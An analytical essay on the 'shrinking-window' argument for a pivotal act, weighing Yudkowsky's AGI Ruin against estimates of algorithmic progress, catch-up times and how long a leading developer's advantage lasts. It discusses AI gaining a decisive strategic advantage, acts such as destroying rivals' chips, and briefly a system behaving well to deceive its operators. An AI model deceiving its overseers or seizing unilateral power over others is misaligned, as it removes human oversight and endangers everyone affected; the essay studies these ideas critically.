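# Must the first developer of powerful AI act before others catch up? The shrinking-window argument for a pivotal act

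## What is the argument that the first capable developer must act quickly?

According to the shrinking-window argument, whoever first builds an artificial intelligence (AI) powerful enough to destroy the world will not be alone for long, because chips get cheaper and methods spread. Sooner or later a careless developer will catch up and lose control of an equally powerful system, so the first developer has to stop the others while it still can. The best-known version is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky is an American writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with at least human ability across most kinds of thinking.

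The leading developer is the company or state that first builds a system with a given dangerous capability, and a follower is any company or state that reaches the same capability later. The window is the time between when the leader reaches that capability and when the first follower does.

### How developers train a frontier model

The most capable models at any given time, known as the frontier, are large neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, or parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them automatically. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A standard procedure then works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts them all to reduce it. Developers repeat this over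 trillions of tokens. They then train the model further on examples of the conduct they want and on tasks with a checkable result, such as programming problems, where training strengthens whatever led to success.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For a standard network, a common rule of thumb puts the first and longest phase at about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations for that phase. The operations run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many simple calculations at once.

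In this debate, "algorithms" means the design of the network, the choice of data and the training procedure. Better algorithms produce the same capability with fewer operations, a gain called algorithmic efficiency. What a developer can build therefore depends on how many operations it can afford and how much capability it gets from each. Training produces the model's weights. It may be very expensive, but copying the weights costs almost nothing, so anyone who steals them, or downloads them where a developer has released them as open weights, avoids the expense of training.

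Alignment means that an AI system pursues what its developers intend. Training does not guarantee this, because it only favours weights that score well, and a system that had learned to look good to its examiners would pass the same tests as one that shared their aims. Verification means gathering enough evidence of alignment to justify relying on a system for a task where failure cannot be undone. A chatbot that writes emails needs less evidence, because its developer can fix mistakes later.

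### Yudkowsky's time limit

In point 4 of the list, Yudkowsky argues that the world can't simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He writes that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to do so too. Over time, weaker and weaker actors, with smaller and smaller shares of the world's computing power, gain the same ability. If all the large developers held back together, they would postpone the time limit this creates. Removing it would require progress in both hardware and software to stop completely worldwide.

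Other people propose building only a weak, harmless system. Yudkowsky replies in point 5 that a sponge is also harmless, but owning one doesn't stop Facebook AI Research, a laboratory at what is now Meta. In his example, that laboratory catches up with the leader and destroys the world six months later. He chose it because he thought its leaders openly disdained talk of AGI safety.

In point 6, he concludes that while only one actor or a few have AGI, they must use it for a "pivotal act", a single very large action that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", using tiny machines that an AI would design and send out to find them. He does not advocate this, because an AI that hunts down chips in an open and complicated environment would be needlessly difficult to align. He uses the example as a mild overestimate of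 how powerful an AI a pivotal act requires. In point 7, he adds that no act weak enough to be safe would be strong enough to work.

Yudkowsky derives neither figure in these points, and elsewhere in the same passages he gives the rival a year, two years or three. The two numbers are roughly consistent, since five followers spread evenly over two years would arrive about one every five months, which puts the first close to the six-month mark. But the first follower need not be the careless one, and if it is cautious, the real deadline comes after the window ends. The figures seem best read as one writer's sense of scale in 2022, to be replaced by measurements where they exist.

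### What makes an act pivotal

The term "pivotal act" has a stricter definition than its casual use suggests. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment concepts, defines pivotal acts as actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Researchers at first called any event of that size "pivotal", including the destruction of humanity. By late 2021 they had narrowed the word to good events that secure a win or make one far more likely. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* recalls people discussing the term only from 2020, and more widely after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. It suggests that most people picked up the term from context without reading the definition.

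Arbital calls "pivotal act" a "guarded" term, meaning that people should resist stretching it to cover their own work. Curing cancer does not qualify, and neither does proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Both would be valuable, but neither would change the danger from AI. The entry illustrates the difference with a deck of cards, dealt until an ace turns up. The aces are superintelligences, AIs far beyond human ability. Red aces are good and black ones are fatal. Slowing the deal by one per cent changes nothing important. A joker that keeps every ace from ever appearing would matter enormously, and so would a card that turned most of the remaining aces red.

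By this definition, an act can be pivotal without interfering with any rival. One of Arbital's examples is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them at ten thousand times normal speed, which gives them practically unlimited time to solve alignment. A world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technology counts as a borderline case. Point 6 of *AGI Ruin* uses a narrower sense, in which the act has to stop everybody else. The shrinking-window argument needs this narrower sense, because the fast researchers help only if they solve alignment before a careless follower builds powerful AI.

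### The argument in six steps

Set out in order, the reasoning is this:

1. The resources needed to build world-ending AI fall steadily.
2. Followers therefore reach the capability soon after the leader.
3. At least one of them will be careless enough to cause a catastrophe.
4. Neither international agreement nor a milder measure will stop them in time.
5. So the leader must stop them while it is alone or nearly so.
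6. So it cannot wait until it has verified its own system.

Premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1, because falling costs show only that followers will arrive eventually. How soon they arrive depends on how fast costs fall and how far behind they start. Suppose the cost of building a dangerous system halves every *T* years, budgets stay fixed and everyone has access to the same methods. A follower with budget *F* then trails a leader with budget *L* by *T* × log₂(*L*/*F*) years. If costs halve yearly, a developer with a quarter of the leader's budget arrives two years later, and one with a thousandth of it arrives about ten years later. So the window can be long even if premise 1 is true, provided the leader far outspends everyone else or keeps its methods secret.

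Premise 3 gets much of its force from the words "at least one". If each of five followers independently had a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe (a figure chosen for illustration), the probability that at least one of them did so would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Assuming independence favours the argument, though. Developers copy each other's precautions and models, so a flaw in a shared method could cause all of them to fail or none.

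Step 5 requires the followers to be close behind, or there is no hurry, but it also requires the leader's AI to be so much stronger than theirs that it can stop them all. Both can be true if capability is rising so fast that a few months' lead makes a great difference in power. They are harder to reconcile if capability is rising more slowly.

### What Yudkowsky says about waiting

Premises 1 to 3 and step 5 are close to what Yudkowsky wrote. Premise 4 is partly in his text. He treats joint restraint by the big developers as mere delay and scoffs at milder uses of AI, though he later called for an enforced moratorium, according to the encyclopedia entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Step 6 is not in his text, as no sentence in his points 4 to 6 advises a developer to launch a system it has not checked.

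He says the time limit is one of two constraints. The other is that humanity must succeed on the "first critical try", because the first time an unaligned system operates at a dangerous level of intelligence, it kills everybody and nobody can learn from the mistake. He writes that either constraint alone would be a terrible challenge by historical standards. Humanity faces both at once, and he expects it to fail.

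Let *V* be the time the leader needs to verify its system once the dangerous capability exists, *A* the time it needs to carry out the act, and *D* the time until a careless follower causes a catastrophe. The leader can verify first and then act only if *V* + *A* is less than *D*. Yudkowsky believes that on the present course it will not be, and he despairs. A reader who wants a plan may prefer to skip verification, which is step 6. That step needs a further premise, that acting unverified gives better odds than letting the deadline pass. *AGI Ruin* offers little support for this premise, because on Yudkowsky's account a misaligned system at this level kills everyone, whoever switches it on. A leader who acts without verifying would then cause the disaster it meant to prevent, some months earlier.

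He grants that the leader could do some of the checking on weaker models before the window opens, since developers can learn a great deal from them without killing anyone, but he doubts that the lessons carry over to more capable systems. Developers cannot train a system by letting it do lethal things and correcting it afterwards, so good behaviour learned in safe conditions has to hold in dangerous ones that the system has never encountered. He also expects some problems to appear only at high capability, such as a system behaving well in order to deceive its operators. If he is right, a large part of *V* falls inside the window whatever the leader does beforehand.

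Yudkowsky requires less evidence of safety than his reputation suggests. He does not ask for proof or certainty, and he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. But he does want justified cause to believe that the system will not kill literally everyone. The claim that the leader "cannot wait until it has verified its own system" is therefore ambiguous. Yudkowsky would agree if it means that the leader cannot hold out for near-certainty, but his text suggests he would disagree if it means that the leader should go ahead with no good reason to expect survivors.

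Others have come closer to step 6. Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), a commentary on a published scenario of fast AI progress, compares superintelligence to the atomic bomb when only one country had it. Alexander writes that whoever gets superintelligence first has a strong incentive to use it right away, perhaps to change a foreign regime without bloodshed. His claim is about incentives, and concerns rivalry between states more than careless laboratories. Still, a developer that felt such an incentive would be under pressure to cut its checks short, even if nobody had advised it to.

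### Earlier versions

The parts of the argument predate the 2022 list. In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) proposed a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point" every eighteen months. The name plays on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. The joke expressed an early form of premise 1. More computing power lets people build an AI with less understanding of what they are doing, but it does not help make the AI friendly.

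The same chapter sorts strategies by how many people have to cooperate. Some need most people, some need everyone, and a "local" strategy needs only one determined group. Yudkowsky thought that halting a technology usually required everyone's cooperation, which he regarded as impossible. A strategy that relies on most people fails if a single defector can destroy the world. That left the local strategy, in which somebody must build a friendly AI at the first attempt, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard.

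In 2006, however, Yudkowsky considered sharp jumps in intelligence likely, so he expected the first AI to pass some threshold of self-improvement to settle the future by itself. The race was to reach that threshold first. Only the 2022 list has a window in which someone must decide whether to act, because its dangerous months come after the threshold, when the leader already has its AI and the others do not.

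Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, examined leads more systematically in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter (Grace, 2014), Bostrom asked whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate the world completely. In some historical technology races, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Whether such a lead is enough depends on the speed of the takeoff, the transition from human-level AI to something radically smarter. *Superintelligence 6*, the summary of the preceding chapter, describes a crossover point after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. If capability doubled every month from then on, a three-month lead would make the leader eight times as capable as its nearest rival, but if it doubled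 every year, the same lead would make the leader only about 19 per cent more capable.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, contributed an opposing view to Grace's summary, arguing that new technologies normally spread and that large groups overtake small ones. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. Kokotajlo (2019) opens *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* by saying that people kept telling him it was very unrealistic for a single project to pull away from everyone else. He replied with historical analogies meant to show that even gradual progress could give one side a decisive lead. The dispute bears on step 5 more than on the window, because if Christiano is right, a developer could lead by six months and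 still be unable to stop anyone.

### How the list looked after four years

Christiano answered *AGI Ruin* within about a week in 2022, agreeing with roughly half of it. In 2026, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong reviewed the list point by point against four more years of AI progress. The reviewer accepted point 5, that a weak and safe system does not remove the danger from stronger ones, but thought point 4 was probably wrong. The reviewer argued that the requirements for training frontier models had grown exponentially since 2022, and that making and running these models took the close cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people. Governments that seriously tried could therefore hold AI back for more than two years, in the reviewer's view, even as algorithms improved.

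One commenter objected that this misread Yudkowsky, who had accepted that powerful actors could delay AGI and denied only that they could delay it forever. The objection is fair as a reading of point 4. It does less to support the shrinking-window argument, because premise 4 says that nothing else will stop the followers *in time*, and a delay of several years could be long enough for verification.

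On point 6, the reviewer objected that "pivotal act" suggests a single dramatic action, which makes the AI's task look harder than it is. The reviewer thought a weaker system might help by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the dangers to legislators or leaving a misaligned AI fewer ways to gather power. The reviewer had also seen no sign of the sudden leaps in capability that Yudkowsky had warned of, although developers were already using AI heavily in their own research. If each model is only a little stronger than the last, developers can check as they go, and less of the work has to be done within the window. One commenter replied that capability can climb smoothly while danger stays near zero and then rises steeply, so a small step can be enough to carry a model past the point where the tests still work. Another argued that the developers' own safety reports already showed assurances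 of safety weakening as models improved.

The reviewer's remark about growing requirements is about the cost of the best model available, which rises when the leading developers choose to spend more. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability, which is what Premise 1 is about, can fall year after year even as the best model gets more expensive.

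## Do the resources needed to build a dangerous AI keep falling?

Matching last year's best model costs less this year because better chips perform more operations per dollar and better methods need fewer operations to get the same result.

The price of hardware is fairly easy to track by dividing the number of operations a chip performs per second by what it costs. The economist William Nordhaus found that the cost of computing, after inflation, fell more than a trillion-fold between 1945 and 2006, according to an early-2025 essay from Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI. That is about 1.6-fold a year. Moore's Law, which predicts a doubling every two years, implies a slower decline of 1.4-fold a year.

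Researchers measure progress in algorithms by picking a level of performance, finding how much training compute an old method and a new one need to reach it, and dividing the first amount by the second. The result is called the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 3 means that the new method needs a third as many operations. In an early example, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. The paper also noted that gains from hardware and algorithms multiply. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations and better algorithms need only a sixth as many, the cost of a given capability falls 8.4-fold.

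With *C* for what the first developer paid, *B* for a follower's budget and *g* for the factor by which the cost falls each year, the earlier formula for a follower's delay in years becomes:

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*g*)

Suppose the leader spent $1 billion and a follower has $10 million. If algorithms improve 6-fold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, *g* is 8.4 and the follower can afford the capability after about 2.2 years. If algorithms improve only 3-fold, *g* is 4.2 and the wait is about 3.2 years. With no algorithmic progress, the wait is nearly 14 years, so the speed of the decline depends mostly on algorithms.

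### How fast do algorithms improve?

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8-fold a year. In early 2025, Epoch AI still put the annual rate at roughly 3-fold, and said it would be higher if it included improvements that developers make after the main phase of training.

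A newer estimate is twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests. They placed models and tests on a single scale, on the assumption that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty. They then split capability into a part that compute explains and a part that it doesn't:

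capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparisons within three families of Meta models gave an average *k* of 0.168. The models in each family differed in size but were built the same way, so little except compute varied. Among the most capable models of their time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

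The weak point is *k*, which is estimated from three families of four models each. One family alone implies a 4-fold yearly gain and another implies 20-fold, and the full range is 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. When Ho and colleagues followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9-fold, with a range of 3 to 40. That estimate seems closer to what premise 1 requires, since a follower with little money will copy the cheapest recipe.

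MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls 16-fold a year, the median across its trend lines. Its author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. The method probably overstates the abilities of newer models. If developers tune them to popular benchmarks, or test questions leak into the training data, a small new model can score as well as a large old one without being as capable.

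The table shows how long the follower with $10 million would wait under each estimate, with hardware improving 1.4-fold a year throughout.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Where the figure comes from | Years until $1 billion becomes $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1-fold (none) | Bottom of the range in Ho and colleagues | 13.7 |
| 2-fold | Bottom of the interval from MIRI | 4.5 |
| 3-fold | Epoch AI, early 2025 | 3.2 |
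| 6-fold | Central estimate in Ho and colleagues | 2.2 |
| 9-fold | Most efficient models in Ho and colleagues | 1.8 |
| 20-fold | Expectation from MIRI | 1.4 |
| 50-fold | Top of the range in Ho and colleagues | 1.1 |

Excluding the first row, the estimated rates differ 25-fold, but the waiting times differ only about fourfold because the formula takes a logarithm. The decimals don't mean much, since Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

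### Anthropic's figures for its own models

Outside researchers usually have to guess how much compute a company used to train a model. In December 2026, Anthropic published some information about its own training compute in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years.

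The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that many of these models took "considerably less", and that the figure covers reinforcement learning, the later phase that strengthens whatever leads to success. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for the company's strongest models to have used more. In early 2025 Anthropic told the business-school professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also below 10²⁶ operations and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). Nearly two years later, most of its models were still below that threshold.

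*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It attributes advances at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the models it covers, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry contributed 7.5-fold. Kaplan's account has the advantage of using the true figures, though only for one company. If outsiders overestimate the compute behind efficient models, they will attribute gains from better methods to compute. The same mistake would make the 6-fold estimate too low.

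*Secret Sauce* also found that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for the same capability. Followers can't use a method that its inventor keeps secret, so the *g* in the formula has to be the rate at which followers' resource requirements fall, which may be much slower than progress inside the leading company. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) accepts that secrecy could substantially slow this decline for smaller developers, but says they still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared. That would preserve premise 1 without establishing how long the window lasts.

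The leaders' own progress may be speeding up. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before later training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR estimated that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thought that gains in compute efficiency were a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. But METR found no equal acceleration in capabilities, and researchers disagree about why.

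### Gains that appear only at large scale

Experiments suggest that a better algorithm often helps some developers more than others, which a single value of *g* can't represent. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls an advance compute-independent if it gives similar gains at any size of training run. A compute-dependent advance helps only with a lot of compute, and at small scale it does little or even does harm.

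They tested several advances on small versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Three compute-independent changes together let a model reach the same performance with about 3.5 times less compute. The compute-dependent changes hurt at the smaller size and had roughly no net effect as the model grew. For advances too large to test this way, they used published results. They estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain in compute efficiency from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which processes all the tokens in a passage at once. The gain was about 7-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token.

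Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a summary by one of the team, credits compute-dependent advances with perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative historical gain. The experiments alone can't establish that figure, because the model had only 165 million weights and, Josephson says, the team relied partly on the literature to classify advances as compute-dependent or not.

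Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the idea more directly. They first varied the components of a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute the older versions needed. Most of the improvements cut compute less than 2-fold, and all of them together cut it less than 10-fold. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale.

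Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that comes from the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between more weights and more text, two advances whose benefit depends on the amount of compute. At 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny run by current standards, the total gain might be only 20-fold, which is less than hardware contributed over a decade. A developer confined to that scale would see algorithms improve about 1.3-fold a year and, in the earlier example, would wait about 7.5 years instead of 2.2. The large figures are long extrapolations, because the biggest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights.

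A follower with $10 million could train at a larger scale, though. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (round numbers, for illustration), the money buys about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is several hundred times the 2023 compute budget at which Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3,360-fold gain. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company trained in about 2.8 million chip-hours, already drew on compute-dependent advances. The followers who lose most are universities and hobbyists. A company with tens of millions of dollars would lose out only if the next big advances bring their gains at scales it can't reach.

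The historical rates also depend on scale. Because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with size, the measured gain rises every year that developers train larger transformers, even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues show this with mixture-of-experts models, whose efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs but is a constant 2-fold higher than that of ordinary transformers. A follower that already uses transformers gets none of that yearly growth, so some of the historical "progress" did not reduce the resources needed to reach a fixed capability.

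The bias towards large scale may not last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found large-scale methods because their compute kept growing. If compute were limited for a long time, they might find better ways to use small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

Better training data may also help small developers more than large ones. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published model recipes with text that anyone can download, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations. On a set of ten fairly easy tests, better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and better model design as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Since the two gains were mostly independent, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold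 a year, which would put the $10 million follower nearly five years behind. Patel and Han suspect that better data matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text along with good.

They also argue that work on model design was valuable mainly because it made very large training runs possible. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes the related point that the work of keeping chips busy as clusters grow looks like no progress at all from outside. A follower that needs only a modest run can skip much of this work.

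These experiments give lower rates than the benchmark studies, partly because they leave out reinforcement learning and unpublished methods. For a well-funded follower, 3-fold to 6-fold a year seems a reasonable working range, with the lower end more likely if leaders keep their best methods secret. The leader usually gets the same gains as followers, and can use them to build a stronger AI with the same money.

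### What could slow the decline?

Hardware does not always get cheaper. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and memory became scarce and expensive in 2026. Android Authority reported that December that the market researcher IDC estimated supply agreements and locked-in AI orders took about half of available capacity. But even if hardware stopped improving altogether, the follower's wait in the example would grow from 2.2 years to 2.6 if algorithms improved 6-fold a year, and from 3.2 years to 4.2 if they improved 3-fold a year.

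Reinforcement learning requires compute that estimates based on pretraining leave out. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than o3, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, but scored 137 to o3's 149. So a developer that matches the leader's pretraining may still have a much less capable model. Anthropic's ceiling of 10²⁶ operations includes reinforcement learning, which suggests that the extra compute has not been prohibitive so far.

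Developers must also pay to run the model once it is trained. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute, but made models substantially more expensive to run. Whether that expense would stop a follower from causing a catastrophe depends on how much computation the catastrophe would take. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it. Running costs are therefore no obstacle if one copy is dangerous, but if the danger requires thousands of copies working for months, a follower could afford to train the system and still be unable to run it at that scale.

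The largest unknown is *C* itself, because nobody has built a world-ending AI or knows what building one would take. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* estimated a probability distribution for the compute needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The method produced an upper bound, so Epoch shifted the distribution towards lower values using its own rule. Epoch also took its starting rate of algorithmic progress, about 2.5-fold a year, from image recognition.

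Even a large error in *C* changes the wait fairly little. If the leader's system costs ten times more than assumed and the follower's budget stays the same, the wait grows by 1.1 years when costs fall 8.4-fold a year, and by 1.6 years when they fall 4.2-fold. The wait is more sensitive to errors in *g*. Every measured rate comes from abilities that models already have and that have been tested. A dangerous capability might depend on something that followers find hard to copy, such as research done by the leader's own unreleased models, and its cost could then fall much more slowly. It could also fall faster if a new design makes large training runs unnecessary. Barnett argues that it may be impossible to know when the world will pass the point of no return, and classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Published methods would remain known even if governments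 tracked chips and restricted their sale.

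## Does falling cost erase the leader's advantage?

The leader also benefits from cheaper training, so it may stay ahead even while everyone else gains abilities that only the leader used to have. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models how both can happen at once.

### How a lead can last while capabilities spread

In their model, a developer invests a sum of money, *i*. With *h* for the conversion of money into operations and *a* for the conversion of operations into performance:

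performance = *a*(*h*(*i*))

Both conversions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same sum buys a better model, for the leader as much as for anyone else.

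In the basic version of the model, budgets stay constant, everyone benefits equally from better chips and methods, and developers can use only the AI models they train themselves. The table applies these assumptions to a case where the cost of reaching any fixed capability falls by three quarters each year. It shows what each developer's latest AI model would have cost to train in year 0, in millions of dollars.

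| Year | Leader (spends $1,024 million) | Mid-sized company (spends $64 million) | Small group (spends $1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 64 | 1 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 256 | 4 |
| 3 | 65,536 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 6 | 4,194,304 | 262,144 | 4,096 |

If a dangerous capability would have cost $4,096 million in year 0, the leader reaches it in year 1, the company in year 3 and the small group in year 6. The leader's model always represents 16 times as much effective investment as the company's, but all three developers eventually reach every fixed capability, and the company always does so two years after the leader.

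Leaders have increased their budgets over time. Pilz and colleagues report that GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. If the leader in the example doubled its spending every year and the company did not, the company would reach the leader's year-4 capability in year 8, so the window would grow from two years to four. The company would still reach any given capability on the same date as before, so the window grows because the leader gets there sooner. That gives the leader more time for verification but also brings forward the danger from its own system.

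Pilz and colleagues expect private advantages to widen the gap further. Leading developers publish less about their methods than they used to, and some design their own chips. Other researchers still learn of their discoveries through leaks and from employees who change jobs, or make the same discoveries independently.

### When does a lasting lead reduce the danger?

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* draws a comparison with chess. A cheap smartphone can now beat any human world champion, and the existence of stronger programs doesn't help the champion. But when two programs play each other, the stronger one still usually wins. Similarly, a lead over other developers is worthless against dangers that arise once an AI can outmatch humans, but it may be decisive where the danger depends on how AIs fare against each other.

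Some dangerous abilities seem to depend on a fixed threshold. Once a model can guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, it matters little that another model could do it better. Other dangers depend on relative strength, such as whether attackers can exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their stronger models to find those flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt this would work as well in biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one had designed.

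The shrinking-window argument relies on both kinds of danger. Premise 2 (followers arrive soon) and premise 3 (one of them causes a catastrophe) depend on a fixed threshold, because the careless follower's system has to be lethal even though the leader's is much stronger. Premise 4 (nothing milder will work) requires the leader's superiority to be of little use for protecting people, while step 5 requires the same superiority to be overwhelming.

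These requirements can be met together only if attacking is much easier than defending. An AI might be able to destroy rivals' chips, for example, and still be unable to protect eight billion people from a new disease. Attack may be that much easier, but falling costs are not evidence that it is. If defence is about as easy as attack, a leader strong enough to carry out step 5 could probably protect the world by milder means, and premise 4 would be false.

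### The case that cheap models will converge on the best ones

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), three researchers at MIT, argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the leader's superiority will fade. They model a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 on every AI model it trains and a leader that starts with the same budget but multiplies it by about 3.6 every year. In their model, chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold for both developers, so the meek developer's effective compute (operations adjusted for better algorithms) grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold.

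They measure ability by a model's loss in predicting text, and take the relation between loss and effective compute *C* from earlier experiments:

loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor, the part of human text that no model can predict. The small exponent means that returns diminish steeply: halving the part of the loss above the floor takes roughly 90 times as much compute. With $1,000 buying about 10²⁰ operations at the start, the leader's advantage after *t* years is approximately:

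gap = 0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155*t*) − 14^(−0.155*t*))

The gap starts at zero and peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, when the leader is spending 70 times as much as the meek developer. After ten years, the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much, but the gap has fallen to 0.09. By then both models are close to the floor, so extra compute can improve them little. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, the peak comes after nine or ten years.

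However, the window can lengthen even as the gap in loss shrinks. Under the same assumptions, the meek developer takes 19 years to match the loss the leader reached in year 10, and the delay keeps growing. So even if the convergence argument is right, it does not support premise 2. It does create a problem for step 5, because by the time a follower reaches a dangerous level, the leader may be only slightly more capable and unable to stop anyone.

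Gundlach and colleagues call the years before convergence a "governance window", when regulators can concentrate on the few large organisations that have powerful models and trusted developers can work out safety procedures before the technology becomes widespread. They also suggest that a safe organisation could gain time for safety research by investing very heavily. This is a gentler use of a head start than Yudkowsky's because it prepares for the followers instead of stopping them.

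#### Does loss measure the right thing?

The argument depends on how well loss measures ability, and o3 gives reason to doubt that measure. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher for capability. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Anyone who tracked only loss would have missed most of the company's progress in that period.

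Gundlach and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They model AI that learns to predict a fixed body of human text, and they are unsure whether their conclusions hold for systems that learn by reinforcement or from AI-generated data. They also accept that tiny differences in loss may matter a great deal in a contest, where an opponent can seek out situations that the weaker system handles badly.

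Their own evidence is mixed. Among models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens, the best score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, quickly approached the best score at any price. But when they compared models by size, a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. They call these data inconclusive. Scores on such a test also have to converge eventually, because no model can score above 100 per cent.

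*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a sequel from the same MIT group, generalizes this point. If a measure of performance has an upper limit, a developer on a fixed budget will eventually close the gap as long as shared progress continues. If the measure has no limit, the gap disappears only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. Many measures people care about grow faster.

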